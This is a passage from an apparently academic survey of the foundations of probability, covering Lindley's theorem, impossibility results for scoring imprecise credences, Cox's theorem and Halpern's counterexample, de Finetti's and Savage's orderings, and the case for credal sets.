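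Critics also need to explain how someone with incoherent credences could assess their own accuracy, because the usual formula for expected value gives odd results when the weights do not sum to 1. Alexander Pruss imagines a critic who calculates expectations in another way that protects them from Dutch books even though their credences are inconsistent. He thinks this critic has plausible replies to the accuracy arguments, and that the arguments therefore give some evidence for probabilism, but not much.

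### Lindley's theorem

In 1982 the statistician Dennis Lindley proved a result that does not require strictly proper rules. Suppose a person expresses their uncertainty about each event as a single number x, the penalties for different events add up, and the penalties change smoothly with x. If no other numbers would do better in every outcome, there is a formula that turns the person's numbers into probabilities. Writing T′(x) and F′(x) for the rates at which the penalty changes with x when the event is true and when it is false, the formula is

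P(x) = F′(x) / (F′(x) − T′(x)).

Lindley's formula gives x for squared error and x² / (x² + (1 − x)²) for cubed error. If we apply cubed error to all six events about the marble, the best equal credences are about 0.41 for each colour and 0.59 for each pair of colours. These credences satisfy the complement rule but not additivity. The formula turns 0.41 into 1/3 and 0.59 into 2/3, so they are the ordinary probabilities on a different scale.

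This weakens Norton's charge, since some of the penalties that seem to favour non-additive beliefs only change the scale. But the theorem's conditions exclude penalties such as the square root of the error, which push people towards 0 or 1. The formula may also give the same probability for different numbers. Under absolute error, for example, it turns every x into 1/2. The original numbers need not obey the complement rule, although the number for A still determines the number for not-A where the formula can be reversed. *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability* (Molinari, 2023) extends the theorem to several non-classical logics, where the transformed numbers obey correspondingly modified laws of probability.

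The main limit is that Lindley gives each event one number from the start, so his theorem does not apply to someone who thinks the evidence supports only a range.

### Why a single score cannot reward an honest interval

The next step is to score ranges directly. A credence of 0.4 to 0.6 in rain would get one penalty if it rains and another if it does not. People with weak evidence would hope that such a range does better than any single number. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no continuous scoring rule whose scores are real numbers is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities.

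The philosophers Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences* (2016), generalised the result slightly and set out six assumptions that cannot all be true:

- Beliefs may be intervals or other sets of numbers.
- Inaccuracy is a single number.
- It depends only on the belief and on whether the claim is true.
- Similar beliefs have similar inaccuracy.
- If a belief is rational by someone's lights, so is any other that is at least as accurate whatever the truth.
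- A rational person considers only their own belief rational, as far as accuracy goes.

The conflict comes from a difference in dimension. An interval has two ends, so the set of all intervals is two-dimensional. Each interval has one penalty if the claim is true and one if it is false, and we can plot the pair as a point on a graph. If one interval's penalties were no higher than another's in both cases, the fifth assumption would require a person with the second interval to consider the first rational too, which contradicts the sixth. So an interval with a lower penalty if the claim is true must have a higher one if it is false, and all the points lie on a single falling curve. A continuous score cannot map a two-dimensional set onto this curve without putting two intervals at the same point. Precise credences avoid the problem because each is only one number.

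Abandoning continuity doesn't help, because the score would have to jump almost everywhere, and neither does allowing infinite penalties. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler instead drop the sixth assumption and require only that people consider their own beliefs rational, even if they consider some other beliefs rational too. This makes scoring possible. But with a few more conditions, such as a better score for an interval that lies wholly closer to the truth, they prove that every interval must have the same score as some precise credence within it. One such rule scores an interval by its midpoint, so the interval from 0 to 1 gets the same score as a credence of 0.5.

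Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She considers a coin whose chance of heads is known only to be between 0.05 and 0.95. Many defenders of imprecise credences think a rational person's credence in heads must then be that whole interval. Her argument relies on a principle she calls Permission, under which a belief is not required if, on every acceptable measure of accuracy, some other belief is no less accurate whatever happens.

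First suppose that accuracy is a number between 0 and 1, that it varies continuously for precise credences, and that nothing dominates a coherent belief, precise or imprecise. Then some precise credence gets the same score as the interval if the coin lands heads. The two must also tie if it lands tails, because otherwise one would dominate the other. So this precise credence is exactly as accurate as the interval in both cases, and by Permission the interval is not required.

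### No merit, or the wrong measure?

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler report that Pettigrew and Leitgeb said in conversation that these results count against imprecise beliefs. Joyce, who defends both the accuracy argument and imprecise beliefs, responded by denying that a single number can measure the inaccuracy of an imprecise belief.

The first reading depends on the premise that accuracy is the only thing that makes a belief good as a belief. Suppose one person has tossed a coin many times and found it to be fair, while another assumes without evidence that it is fair. Both have a credence of 0.5 in heads on the next toss, so they will be equally accurate about it, but the first person's belief is better supported. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler conclude that imprecision reflects the quality of the evidence and is not meant to make beliefs more accurate. This seems a fair answer, but it means that anyone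 who says rationality requires imprecise beliefs must accept a standard of rationality besides accuracy.

On the second reading, the inaccuracy of an interval might itself be a range. If a claim is true, a credence of 1/3 to 2/3 has a squared error between 1/9 and 4/9. A credence of 0.5 has a squared error of 1/4, which falls inside that range, so neither belief is clearly more accurate.

Schoenfield has a second argument for this case. It allows any score that depends only on the person's confidence in each claim and on which claims are true. Someone with the interval from 0.05 to 0.95 for heads has the same interval for tails, so their accuracy is the same whichever way the coin lands. The same is true of someone with 0.5 for each. If the interval were more accurate than 0.5 for one outcome, it would be more accurate for both and would dominate a coherent belief. The assumptions exclude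 this, so the interval is never more accurate than 0.5.

But "never more accurate" is a weaker claim here than it was with numerical scores. Two ranges may be impossible to compare, in which case the interval and the precise credence are not equally good, so it is less clear that Permission should apply. The argument also works in reverse, because the precise credence of 0.5 is never more accurate than the interval. By Permission, nobody would then be required to have a credence of 0.5 in heads, even for a coin they know to be fair. Schoenfield takes this as a reason for accuracy theorists to deny that imprecise credences are permitted. A defender of imprecision could just as well take it as a reason to reject Permission for beliefs whose accuracy cannot be compared.

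The impossibility results therefore show that pursuing accuracy, measured by one number, gives no reason to prefer an interval, but they do not show that imprecise beliefs are defective. People who blame the measure need to offer a better one, and a set of scores that cannot rank an interval against its midpoint is not yet much help.

### Scoring intervals by their use

Another test in recent work on forecasting is calibration, the match between forecasts and how often events occur. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) counts interval forecasts as calibrated if the number of events that happen is between the sum of the lower values and the sum of the upper values. Ten daily forecasts of a 20% to 40% chance of rain pass if it rains on two, three or four of the days. A forecaster who always gives the interval from 0 to 1 will always pass, so this test needs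 to be combined with one that penalises vagueness.

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) argue in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* that imprecise forecasts can be judged only relative to a decision and a model of how the data arise. In their scheme, the forecast's user chooses the action whose worst expected loss over the interval is smallest, and the forecast's score is the loss that results from that action. Suppose the forecast for rain is 20% to 40%, getting wet is a loss of 20 and carrying an umbrella is a loss of 7. Without the umbrella, the worst expected loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8, which is more than 7, so the user carries it. A precise forecast of 40% would have led to the same choice.

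The interval becomes useful when the forecaster does not know which decision the user faces. Suppose the user also has a garden, where watering costs 15 and leaving the plants dry on a day without rain costs 20. The worst expected loss from not watering is 0.8 × 20 = 16, so the user waters. A user who minimised expected loss under a precise forecast would never both take the umbrella and water the garden, since the first requires a chance of rain above 35% and the second requires one below 25%. The score assumes that the user is cautious in both directions, and whether anyone should be is a separate question. Fröhlich and Williamson also find that the forecast with the best score need not be calibrated, whereas for precise forecasts aiming for the best score is consistent with aiming for calibration.

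In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) ask how to get a forecaster to report an interval honestly. They first confirm that no fixed score can do this without more information about how the decision-maker will use the forecast. If a forecaster's belief in rain is 0.5 to 0.7 and the decision-maker has announced that they will act on the midpoint, the forecaster loses nothing by reporting exactly 0.6 instead of the interval.

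Their solution is for the decision-maker to announce the odds of each choice of weights, then draw the weights at random after receiving the report. The forecaster receives a share of whatever the decision earns. With a weight of 1/4 on the lower end, an honest report leads the decision-maker to act on 0.65, while a report of 0.6 leads them to act on 0.6 whatever the weights. Because any weights might be drawn, a false report risks a worse decision by the forecaster's own standards, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. This requires the decision-maker to have a single best action for each probability, and the forecaster to evaluate their prospects with whatever weights are drawn, although an imprecise belief provides no reason to prefer one set of weights to another.

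## From comparisons to numbers: Cox's theorem and orderings of likelihood

Some arguments for probability don't start from bets or penalties. In 1946 the American physicist Richard Cox derived the complement rule from two conditions on how the plausibility of one claim depends on the plausibility of others. De Finetti started from judgements that one event is at least as likely as another, and Savage from preferences between acts. All three assumed that a rational person can compare the likelihood of any two events.

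### Cox's axioms

Cox (1961), in *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, bases the theory on two axioms:

- **Negation:** the probability of a claim on given evidence determines the probability of its denial on the same evidence.
- **Conjunction:** the probability that two claims are both true depends only on the probability of one of them, and on the probability of the other if the first is true.

To illustrate the conjunction axiom, he uses Sir John Mandeville's report that Noah's Ark was still visible on Mount Ararat. The report is probable only if Mandeville was probably writing from memory, his memory was probably sound, and the people he relied on had probably seen the Ark.

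Suppose each plausibility is a real number. The negation axiom then means that there is a function S which turns the plausibility x of any claim into the plausibility S(x) of its denial. Denying a claim twice gives the original claim back, so

S(S(x)) = x.

Many functions satisfy this equation, including S(x) = 1 − x and S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x). The second gives "no rain" a plausibility of 1/3 when rain has 1/2, and 1/2 when rain has 1/3. The conjunction axiom is needed to narrow the choice.

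### From conjunctions to the complement rule

Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, sets out the proof in steps. Let F be the function that combines two plausibilities into the plausibility of a conjunction. For three claims A, B and C, we can combine A with "B and C", or "A and B" with C. Both routes lead to the same claim, so

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

Multiplication has this property, called associativity. The mathematician János Aczél proved that every continuous, strictly increasing F with this property is multiplication on a suitable scale. So after a change of scale, the plausibility of "A and B" is the plausibility of B times the plausibility of A given B.

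The next step is to work out the plausibility of "B but not A" in two ways. Let y be the plausibility of B and x the plausibility of "A and B". The plausibility of A given B is x/y, so "B but not A" has the value y S(x/y). The other route starts from "not both A and B", which has the value S(x). If B is false, A and B are not both true, so "not B" has the value S(y)/S(x) given "not both". B itself then has the value S(S(y)/S(x)) given "not both". Multiplying this by S(x) gives "B but not A" again, so

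y S(x/y) = S(x) S(S(y)/S(x)).

The function (1 − x)/(1 + x) fails this test. If B has a plausibility of 1/2, and so does A given B, the left side is 1/6 and the right side is 6/35. The continuous, decreasing functions that pass both tests are those for which some positive number m gives

xᵐ + S(x)ᵐ = 1.

If we replace every plausibility x by p = xᵐ, the complement rule holds, and the new values still multiply as before. With m = 2, for example, someone might give rain 0.6 and no rain 0.8. These sum to 1.4, but their squares, 0.36 and 0.64, sum to 1.

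As in Lindley's theorem about penalties, the original numbers are probabilities on another scale. Cox compares the choice of scale to measuring the steepness of a staircase as an angle or as the ratio of a step's height to its width.

### What the axioms exclude

A change of scale does not help someone who wants to give low numbers to both rain and no rain. Suppose they draw a ball from a bag of 100, 40 of them black, and give 0.4 to black and 0.6 to another colour. They know little about the weather in a distant city, and give 0.4 to rain there and 0.4 to no rain. No function S can turn the number for an event into the number for its complement in both cases, because S(0.4) would have to be both 0.6 and 0.4.

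Cox defends the negation axiom by pointing out that an argument that makes a claim more probable makes its denial less probable, which he thought all schools could accept. The person with the bag can accept it, since a forecast of rain would raise their number for rain and lower their number for no rain. But this does not imply that the number for rain determines the number for no rain.

Van Horn acknowledges that the negation axiom is tied to the use of a single number, since anyone who lets the plausibilities of a claim and its negation vary independently needs two numbers for each claim. He defends a single number on practical grounds, as the simplest option and one that lets people choose by maximising expected utility. This is a good reason to try one number first, but it does not show that a person with weak evidence is wrong to use two.

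The conjunction axiom is also open to doubt. Norton (2007), in *Probability Disassembled*, considers a scale that grades uncertain claims only as "low" or "high", depending on whether their probability is below or above 1/2. Two independent claims with probabilities of 0.9 are both high, and so is their conjunction, at 0.81. Two independent claims with probabilities of 0.6 are also both high, but their conjunction is low, at 0.36. The grades of two claims therefore do not determine the grade of their conjunction. Norton suspects that the axiom is uncontroversial only to people who already have the product rule in mind.

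Van Horn does rule out some alternatives, such as making the plausibility of "A and B" depend only on the separate plausibilities of A and B. On one toss of a fair coin, heads and tails are equally plausible, but "heads and heads" is as plausible as heads, while "heads and tails" is impossible. Even so, he finds no completely compelling reason to prefer Cox's version to three more complicated ones.

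### Halpern's counterexample

The proof also has a gap. The argument for associativity covers only triples of plausibilities that occur together in some chain of claims. If there are finitely many outcomes, only finitely many triples occur, and F may not be associative on the others.

Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, uses this gap to construct an example with twelve outcomes in four groups of three. Each outcome has a weight, and the plausibility of an event is normally its share of the weight that the evidence leaves open. But when the evidence leaves all of group 4 open, Halpern moves a tiny weight δ from that group's first outcome to its second. He also multiplies the weights in groups 2 to 4 by very large and very different factors to keep the groups from interfering with one another. The table omits these factors.

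| Group | Weights | First outcome, given the first two | First two outcomes, given all three | First outcome, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row, F must turn the first two fractions into the third. Combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in the two possible orders gives

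F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19

F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19.

The results differ, so F is not associative, and no change of scale can turn it into multiplication. Yet Halpern proves that a smooth, increasing F fits all the plausibilities in the example, so both of Cox's axioms hold.

Halpern's example shows that Cox's argument for the complement rule fails, but the rule itself still holds in the example. S(x) is 1 − x, and the plausibilities on any fixed evidence are additive. The failure is in how plausibilities on different evidence fit together.

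Further assumptions can repair the theorem. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) counts a proof by the mathematician Jeff Paris among the few correct ones. Paris assumes that for any three numbers between 0 and 1, some chain of events has successive plausibilities as close to those numbers as we like. This assumption requires infinitely many events.

In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern lists several ways to extend the result to finite problems. We can add an endless series of irrelevant coin tosses to the problem, or require the same F and S to work for all finite problems together. We can also assume that the equations for F and S hold for all numbers, including those that are not the plausibility of any claim. Cox made this last assumption in 1946, which Halpern admits he overlooked. Halpern considers all these assumptions strong and arguably unnatural,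 and notes that the versions of the theorem he knows exclude beliefs with only finitely many grades.

Van Horn replies that a logic that applies to only one problem has little value, and that even a finite problem allows infinitely many states of information. For example, if all we know about a point is that it lies on the perimeter of a right-angled triangle, the plausibility that it lies on the vertical side changes smoothly with the triangle's shape. This is a good answer for anyone who wants a general system of reasoning with finely graded beliefs, but someone who grades claims only as low or high does not want such a system.

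### When "A or not-A" is not certain

Cox also takes classical logic for granted. The equation S(S(x)) = x requires a double denial to be equivalent to the original claim, and his algebra treats "A or not-A", the law of excluded middle, as a truism. The philosopher Mark Colyvan examines these assumptions in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* (2004) and argues that the theorem does not show probability to be the only coherent way to represent uncertainty.

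Intuitionistic logic, which grew out of the view that a mathematical claim is true only if it has a proof, accepts neither principle in general. Weatherson (2001), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, adapts the probability axioms to it. Since A and not-A cannot both hold, additivity still gives

P(A) + P(not-A) = P(A or not-A),

but the right-hand side may now be less than 1.

Suppose we ask whether it rained during a medieval battle. A person thinks there is a 35% chance that historians will find a record of rain, a 25% chance that they will find a record of dry weather, and a 40% chance that they will never find out. If a claim holds only once someone has established it, "rain or no rain" holds only if a record turns up. Then

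P(rain) + P(no rain) = 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60.

Additivity still holds, but the complement rule fails. The person can also sell tickets on rain and no rain at 35p and 25p without facing a sure loss, as long as a ticket pays only when someone settles the question. A trader who buys both for 60p gets nothing back if no record turns up.

A defender of the complement rule can read the 0.35 as the probability that historians will find evidence of rain, and the 0.25 as the probability that they will find evidence of dry weather. Neither claim is the negation of the other, so classical probability already allows their probabilities to sum to 0.60. Weatherson directs his arguments mainly at people who already connect truth with what can be known, and accepts that others may see this connection as a drawback.

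His proposal also hardly helps someone with weak evidence about tomorrow's weather, at least if we explain it by when bets pay. Everyone will know by tomorrow night whether it rained, so the question is practically certain to be settled, and the probabilities of rain and no rain must sum to about 1 however little anyone knows today.

### Ranking events by likelihood

De Finetti proposed starting from comparisons instead of numbers. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives his conditions on judgements that one event is at least as likely as another:

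- Any two events can be compared. This is completeness.
- The comparisons are transitive, so if A is likelier than B and B is likelier than C, A is likelier than C.
- A certain event is likelier than an impossible one, and nothing is less likely than an impossible event.
- If C cannot happen together with A or with B, then A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C".

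For example, someone who thinks Bob is more likely to be German than French should also think he is more likely to be German or Russian than French or Russian.

The condition about adding C implies a comparative version of the complement rule, in which not-B is at least as likely as not-A whenever A is at least as likely as B. Removing the outcomes that A and B share leaves the comparison unchanged, and so does then adding to both sides the outcomes that belong to neither. Together, these steps turn A into not-B and B into not-A.

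De Finetti conjectured that his conditions were enough to guarantee a matching probability function. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg disproved this with a five-outcome example. In one version, five horses, a, b, c, d and e, run a race that exactly one of them wins. We give the horses weights of 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10, in that order, and rank groups of horses by total weight. If we ignore horses that belong to both groups, exactly four pairs of groups tie. A racegoer breaks these ties as follows.

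| The winner is more likely to be | than to be | Weight of each group |
|---|---|---|
| d | a or c | 6 |
| b or c | a or d | 7 |
| a or e | c or d | 11 |
| a, c or d | b or e | 12 |

The resulting ranking satisfies all of de Finetti's conditions, but no additive probabilities fit it. Each horse appears as often in the left-hand column as in the middle one (twice for a, c and d, once for b and e), so the two columns must have the same total probability. But each group on the left is ranked likelier than the group beside it, which would make the left-hand total larger.

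The complement rule still holds in this example. The race has 32 events, including the impossible and the certain one, and the racegoer ranks them without ties. If we number them from 0 to 31 in order of likelihood and divide by 31, the numbers for each event and its negation sum to 1, because negation reverses the order. De Finetti's conditions therefore guarantee the complement rule on a suitable scale, but not additivity.

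With finitely many events, adding a stronger condition to the others guarantees a matching probability function. The condition applies to two lists with the same number of events where, whatever happens, equally many events on each list occur. If every event on list 1 except the last is at least as likely as its counterpart on list 2, then the last event on list 2 must be at least as likely as the last on list 1. The racegoer's judgements violate this condition. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* remarks that many people find it hard to accept such a complicated condition as a basic norm of rationality.

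The condition is easier to understand with tickets. If the racegoer had a £1 ticket on each of the four groups on the left, they would together pay exactly as much as £1 tickets on the four groups beside them, whichever horse won. It therefore seems odd to favour the left-hand ticket in every pair. But this reasoning assumes that judgements about separate tickets carry over to the whole collection, which is close to the package assumption in the betting argument. Someone who rejected the package assumption has little reason to accept this one.

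### Savage's preferences among acts

A ranking of finitely many events usually fits many probability functions. Someone whose only judgement is that rain is more likely than no rain could have any credence in rain above 0.5. In 1954 Savage found conditions under which exactly one function fits. He started from preferences between acts, where an act is anything that produces an outcome in each possible state of the world. If a person would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it snows, Savage infers that they consider rain more likely.

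Savage's best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, applies to two acts that have the same result if some event happens. Changing that shared result must not change which act the person prefers. For acts that offer a prize, this gives de Finetti's condition about adding C, because a ticket on "A or C" and a ticket on "B or C" both pay if C happens. Many people make choices that violate the axiom in an experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg.

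Another axiom says that there are events as improbable as the person likes, which makes exact measurement possible. A long series of fair coin tosses can provide these events. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely sequences. If someone considers rain likelier than getting one of 307 chosen sequences, but less likely than getting one of 308, their probability of rain is between 0.2998 and 0.3008. Since negation reverses the order, their probability of no rain is between 0.6992 and 0.7002. More tosses narrow both ranges towards single numbers that sum to 1.

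Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy all his axioms, the person prefers acts with higher expected utility, calculated with a unique probability function. Norton calls the method circular because a person's preferences between prizes for different events are transitive only if their beliefs about those events are, so Savage's axiom of transitive preferences already assumes transitive beliefs. This need not trouble anyone who accepts the axioms for preferences on other grounds. But the same point applies to completeness, because someone who cannot compare the likelihood of two events may be unable to rank the two prizes.

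### Does reason require completeness?

De Finetti and Savage assume completeness openly. Cox assumes it by making plausibility a real number, since for any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. As Halpern notes, this commits him to saying that any two beliefs can be compared.

Completeness allows a person to consider two events equally likely, so a critic has to show that having no view is different, which the small-improvement test does. Suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 1,000 at random. Asked whether "500 or lower" is more or less likely than rain in a distant city, a person says neither. If they consider the two equally likely, then by transitivity they must consider "501 or lower" likelier than rain. If they still have no view when comparing "501 or lower" with rain, they had not judged "500 or lower" and rain equally likely.

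The test works for preferences too. Someone who is indifferent between two tickets will prefer either one if a penny is added to it, while someone who has not ranked them may still have no preference after the penny is added. A person might overlook a difference of one number in a thousand, but nobody overlooks the difference between 200 and 600, and someone who knows little about the city might have no view anywhere in that range. A defender of completeness could answer that the person has an exact ranking without knowing it. The test cannot rule this out, but it is hard to see what would make one hidden ranking the correct one.

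The main argument for completeness is that people have to choose. Someone who must take either the ticket on rain or the ticket on the machine will take one of them, and it seems natural to treat that choice as a preference. Incomplete preferences can also lose a person money. Someone with no preference between the two tickets, whether or not a penny is added to the machine ticket, might swap the machine ticket and a penny for the rain ticket, then swap the rain ticket for the machine ticket alone, and end up with the original ticket and a penny less.

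Neither point shows that a rational person must have a view about every pair of events. People can pick one of two tickets without judging it better, and someone who remembers the first swap can refuse the second.

Kaplan argues that a person should not have to rank two options when the evidence gives them no basis for it, and that requiring a ranking anyway demands false precision. Joyce also denies that rationality demands completeness. He requires only that a rational person's judgements can be extended to a complete ranking that satisfies the other conditions.

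Norton, who credits the general point to Keynes, adds an argument from symmetry. Suppose evidence supports one claim to a degree between 0.01 and 0.99, and another to a degree between 0.49 and 0.51. Both ranges are centred on 0.5, so if we must compare them, symmetry requires us to call them equal. But that ignores the difference in width, which was meant to represent a difference in the evidence. The argument persuades only those who already accept that support can come in ranges, which a personalist would reject. Kaplan's argument does not depend on that assumption and seems stronger.

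If we drop completeness but keep Joyce's requirement, we get sets of probability functions. Each comparison a person makes excludes the functions that disagree with it, and the functions that remain form a credal set. If the complete ranking also satisfies the condition about lists, at least one function remains. The racegoer's four judgements exclude every function, so they fail Joyce's requirement even if the racegoer makes no other comparisons.

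Suppose someone considers rain more likely than "200 or lower" and less likely than "600 or lower", and has no other view about it. Across the remaining functions, the probability of rain takes every value between 0.2 and 0.6, and the probability of no rain takes every value between 0.4 and 0.8. Some of these functions give rain a higher probability than no rain and others give it a lower one, so the person ranks neither above the other. If the person later decides that rain is less likely than no rain, only the functions that give rain a probability below 0.5 remain.

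## The case for sets of probabilities

Suppose a factory bends coins, and its records show only that each coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. Someone about to toss one could represent their beliefs with a credal set containing one probability function for each chance in that range. The function that assigns 0.4 to heads assigns 0.6 to tails, and the one that assigns 0.7 to heads assigns 0.3 to tails.

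| | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Tails | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Sum** | **0.7** | **1.3** |

As with the urn of marbles, every function in the set obeys the complement rule, but the lower probabilities sum to less than 1 and the upper probabilities sum to more than 1. The philosophers Isaac Levi, Mark Kaplan and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley all hold that a rational person's beliefs can have this form.

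### Walley's conditions

Walley applies the one-sided prices of the betting argument to gambles as well as tickets. A gamble is any payoff that depends on what happens, and L(X) is the most that a person would pay for the gamble X, with all amounts in units of value. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, calls a person's prices for all gambles coherent if they meet three conditions:

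- L(X) is at least the smallest payoff that X can give.
- For any positive number c, L(cX) = c × L(X), so doubling the stakes doubles the price.
- L(X + Y) ≥ L(X) + L(Y), so two gambles together are worth at least the sum of their separate prices.

The lower probability of an event is the price L of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. Tickets on heads and tails together always pay exactly 1, so

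L(heads) + L(tails) ≤ L(a sure payment of 1) = 1.

This is half of the complement rule. The other half requires the third condition to be an equality, which it is if the person's prices are fair prices.

Coherence requires more than avoiding a sure loss. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* gives the example of a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn. One prize pays €10,000 for green, €5,000 for red and nothing for black. Another pays nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000 for black. The contestant will pay up to €5,000 for the first prize and €4,000 for the second, but will not sell the second for less than €6,000. No combination of these trades guarantees a loss, but refusing to sell the second prize for less than €6,000 is inconsistent with being willing to pay €5,000 for the first.

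| Trade | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the first prize for €5,000 | +€5,000 | €0 | −€5,000 |
| Sell the second prize for €5,000 | +€5,000 | €0 | −€4,000 |

The sale never turns out worse than the purchase, so someone who accepts the purchase should accept the sale too.

Buying prices are coherent if and only if they are the lowest expected values given by some set of probability functions. Walley's conditions and credal sets are therefore two descriptions of the same theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* presents this result as a counterpart of the Dutch book theorem with a weaker premise, since it does not assume fair prices. Coherent fair prices determine a single probability function, but different sets can produce the same buying prices. For one toss of the bent coin, a set with only the functions at 0.4 and 0.7 gives the same prices as the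 full range between them.

### Why the set says more than the range

Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, imagines someone who judges that the home team in a football match is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. Across the probability functions that fit these judgements, the probability of a win ranges from 1/3 to 1/2, a draw from 1/4 to 1/2, and a loss from 0 to 1/3.

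These ranges do not preserve the second judgement. Probabilities of 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss fit all three ranges but make a draw more likely than a win. A bet that gains £1 on a win and loses £1 on a draw has an expected value of at least zero under the three judgements, but it could be as low as −17p under the ranges alone. If we learn that the team did not lose, the lowest probability of a win is 1/2 under the judgements and 2/5 under the ranges.

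Rinard (2013) points out in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that two claims can have the same range of probabilities even when a person is more confident of one of them. For example, a coin's chance of heads, x, could be anything strictly between 0 and 1. The probability of heads on the first toss is x, and the probability of heads on both of the first two tosses is x². Both probabilities range over everything between 0 and 1, yet every function in the set makes heads on the first toss more likely than heads on both.

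### Arbitrary decimals

The most familiar argument for credal sets is that any exact credence, such as 0.75 in more than four degrees of warming by 2080, is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this event with getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin, which has a probability of exactly 0.75. A credence of 0.7497 would make the warming slightly less likely than getting a head, and it is hard to see what climate evidence could settle that. Kaplan adds that a person who names 0.8 because someone insists on a number does not gain a reason for 0.8 by doing so.

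In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton argues that almost everyone already accepts some imprecision. Clifton imagines a friend who says the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, and Clifton doubts that precision finer than one in a thousand could ever be reasonable here. The friend could defend the extra decimals with the usual arguments for exact credences, such as that people with imprecise credences can be exploited, or that refusing to guess further is giving up. Clifton concludes that anyone who finds these defences unpersuasive has no objection in principle to imprecision and can argue only about how much a particular case calls for.

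One reader of Clifton's essay replied that exact credences belong to ideal reasoners, whom real people should try to approximate. Another pointed out that 0.5 is just as exact as 0.50496847 and almost equally accurate. This second reader thought the long number sounds silly because it suggests that new information would hardly change the estimate.

The second reply explains why nobody should announce the long number, but it gives no reason to have a credence of exactly 0.5 rather than 0.501. Clifton's argument seems to show that most people tolerate a little imprecision. With a range of 0.499 to 0.501, the lower probabilities of the event and its complement sum to 0.998. A personalist can treat the missing 0.002 as a rounding error, but wider ranges need further arguments.

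### Suspending judgement

One argument for sets of probabilities is that people with hardly any evidence should be able to suspend judgement. Adam Elga, who himself thinks credences should be exact, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. No single number seems right for how confident an onlooker should be that the next object will be toothpaste.

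Someone who suspends judgement might also want to avoid betting either way. An exact credence does not allow this, because the two sides of a bet have expected values of e and −e, and at least one of these is zero or more. With the bent coin, the expected gain from buying a ticket on heads at 50p ranges from −10p to +20p, so neither buying nor selling is clearly acceptable.

The philosopher Franz Huber makes a related point about evidence. If the lower probability of A measures how far the evidence supports A, then

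1 − (lower probability of A + lower probability of not-A)

measures how far the evidence is silent about A. This is 0.3 for the bent coin. For exact credences it is always zero, so on this reading the complement rule implies that evidence is never silent about anything.

Defenders of exact credences usually reply that spreading probability evenly is a way of suspending judgement. For a single coin this means a credence of 0.5. More generally it means maximising entropy, which is roughly choosing the most even probabilities that fit what the person knows. Walley objects that in the football example maximising entropy gives 1/3 to each result, just as it would for someone who had made none of the three judgements.

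Another difficulty is that an even spread depends on how we describe the quantity. The philosopher Jake Chandler has argued this in general terms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls. Suppose the time is between one and two hours and we measure the rate as 1 divided by the time, so that it lies between 1/2 and 1. Spreading probability evenly over the time gives a probability of 2/3 that the ice stays for more than 80 minutes, but spreading it evenly over the rate gives 1/2. The set of all probability functions is the same under either description.

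A bolder reply, in the spirit of William James, is that people may believe whatever fits their evidence, so they never need to suspend judgement. This is close to the view of de Finetti and Ramsey. It also answers the charge of arbitrariness, because if rationality permits many credences in rain, a person can hold one of them without evidence that favours it over nearby ones. The two sides then disagree about whether holding an exact credence requires evidence that singles it out.

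Even with credal sets, suspension of judgement has limits. Kaplan, Walley and Joyce have recommended the whole range from 0 to 1 for a claim about which a person has no evidence. Rinard considers someone who knows that one urn contains only green marbles and knows nothing about the colours in another. This person should be more confident of drawing green from the first urn than from the second. Every function in the person's set gives green from the first urn a probability of 1, so every function must give green from the second a probability below 1, and the range for the second cannot be the whole interval from 0 to 1.

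Removing the endpoints is not enough. Suppose a third urn contains a million marbles, all green except one. The person should be more confident of drawing green from this urn than from the unknown one, so every function must give green from the unknown urn a probability below 0.999999. Defenders of the full range would have to deny these comparisons, which is hard to do. Rinard's argument still allows a very wide range.

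### Known parts and an unknown whole

Imprecision can also follow from exact probabilities. Suppose a harbour's records show that 60% of days are windy and 60% are wet, but not how often a day is both. Since 60% and 60% make 120%, at least 20% of days must be both, and at most 60% can be. In general,

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

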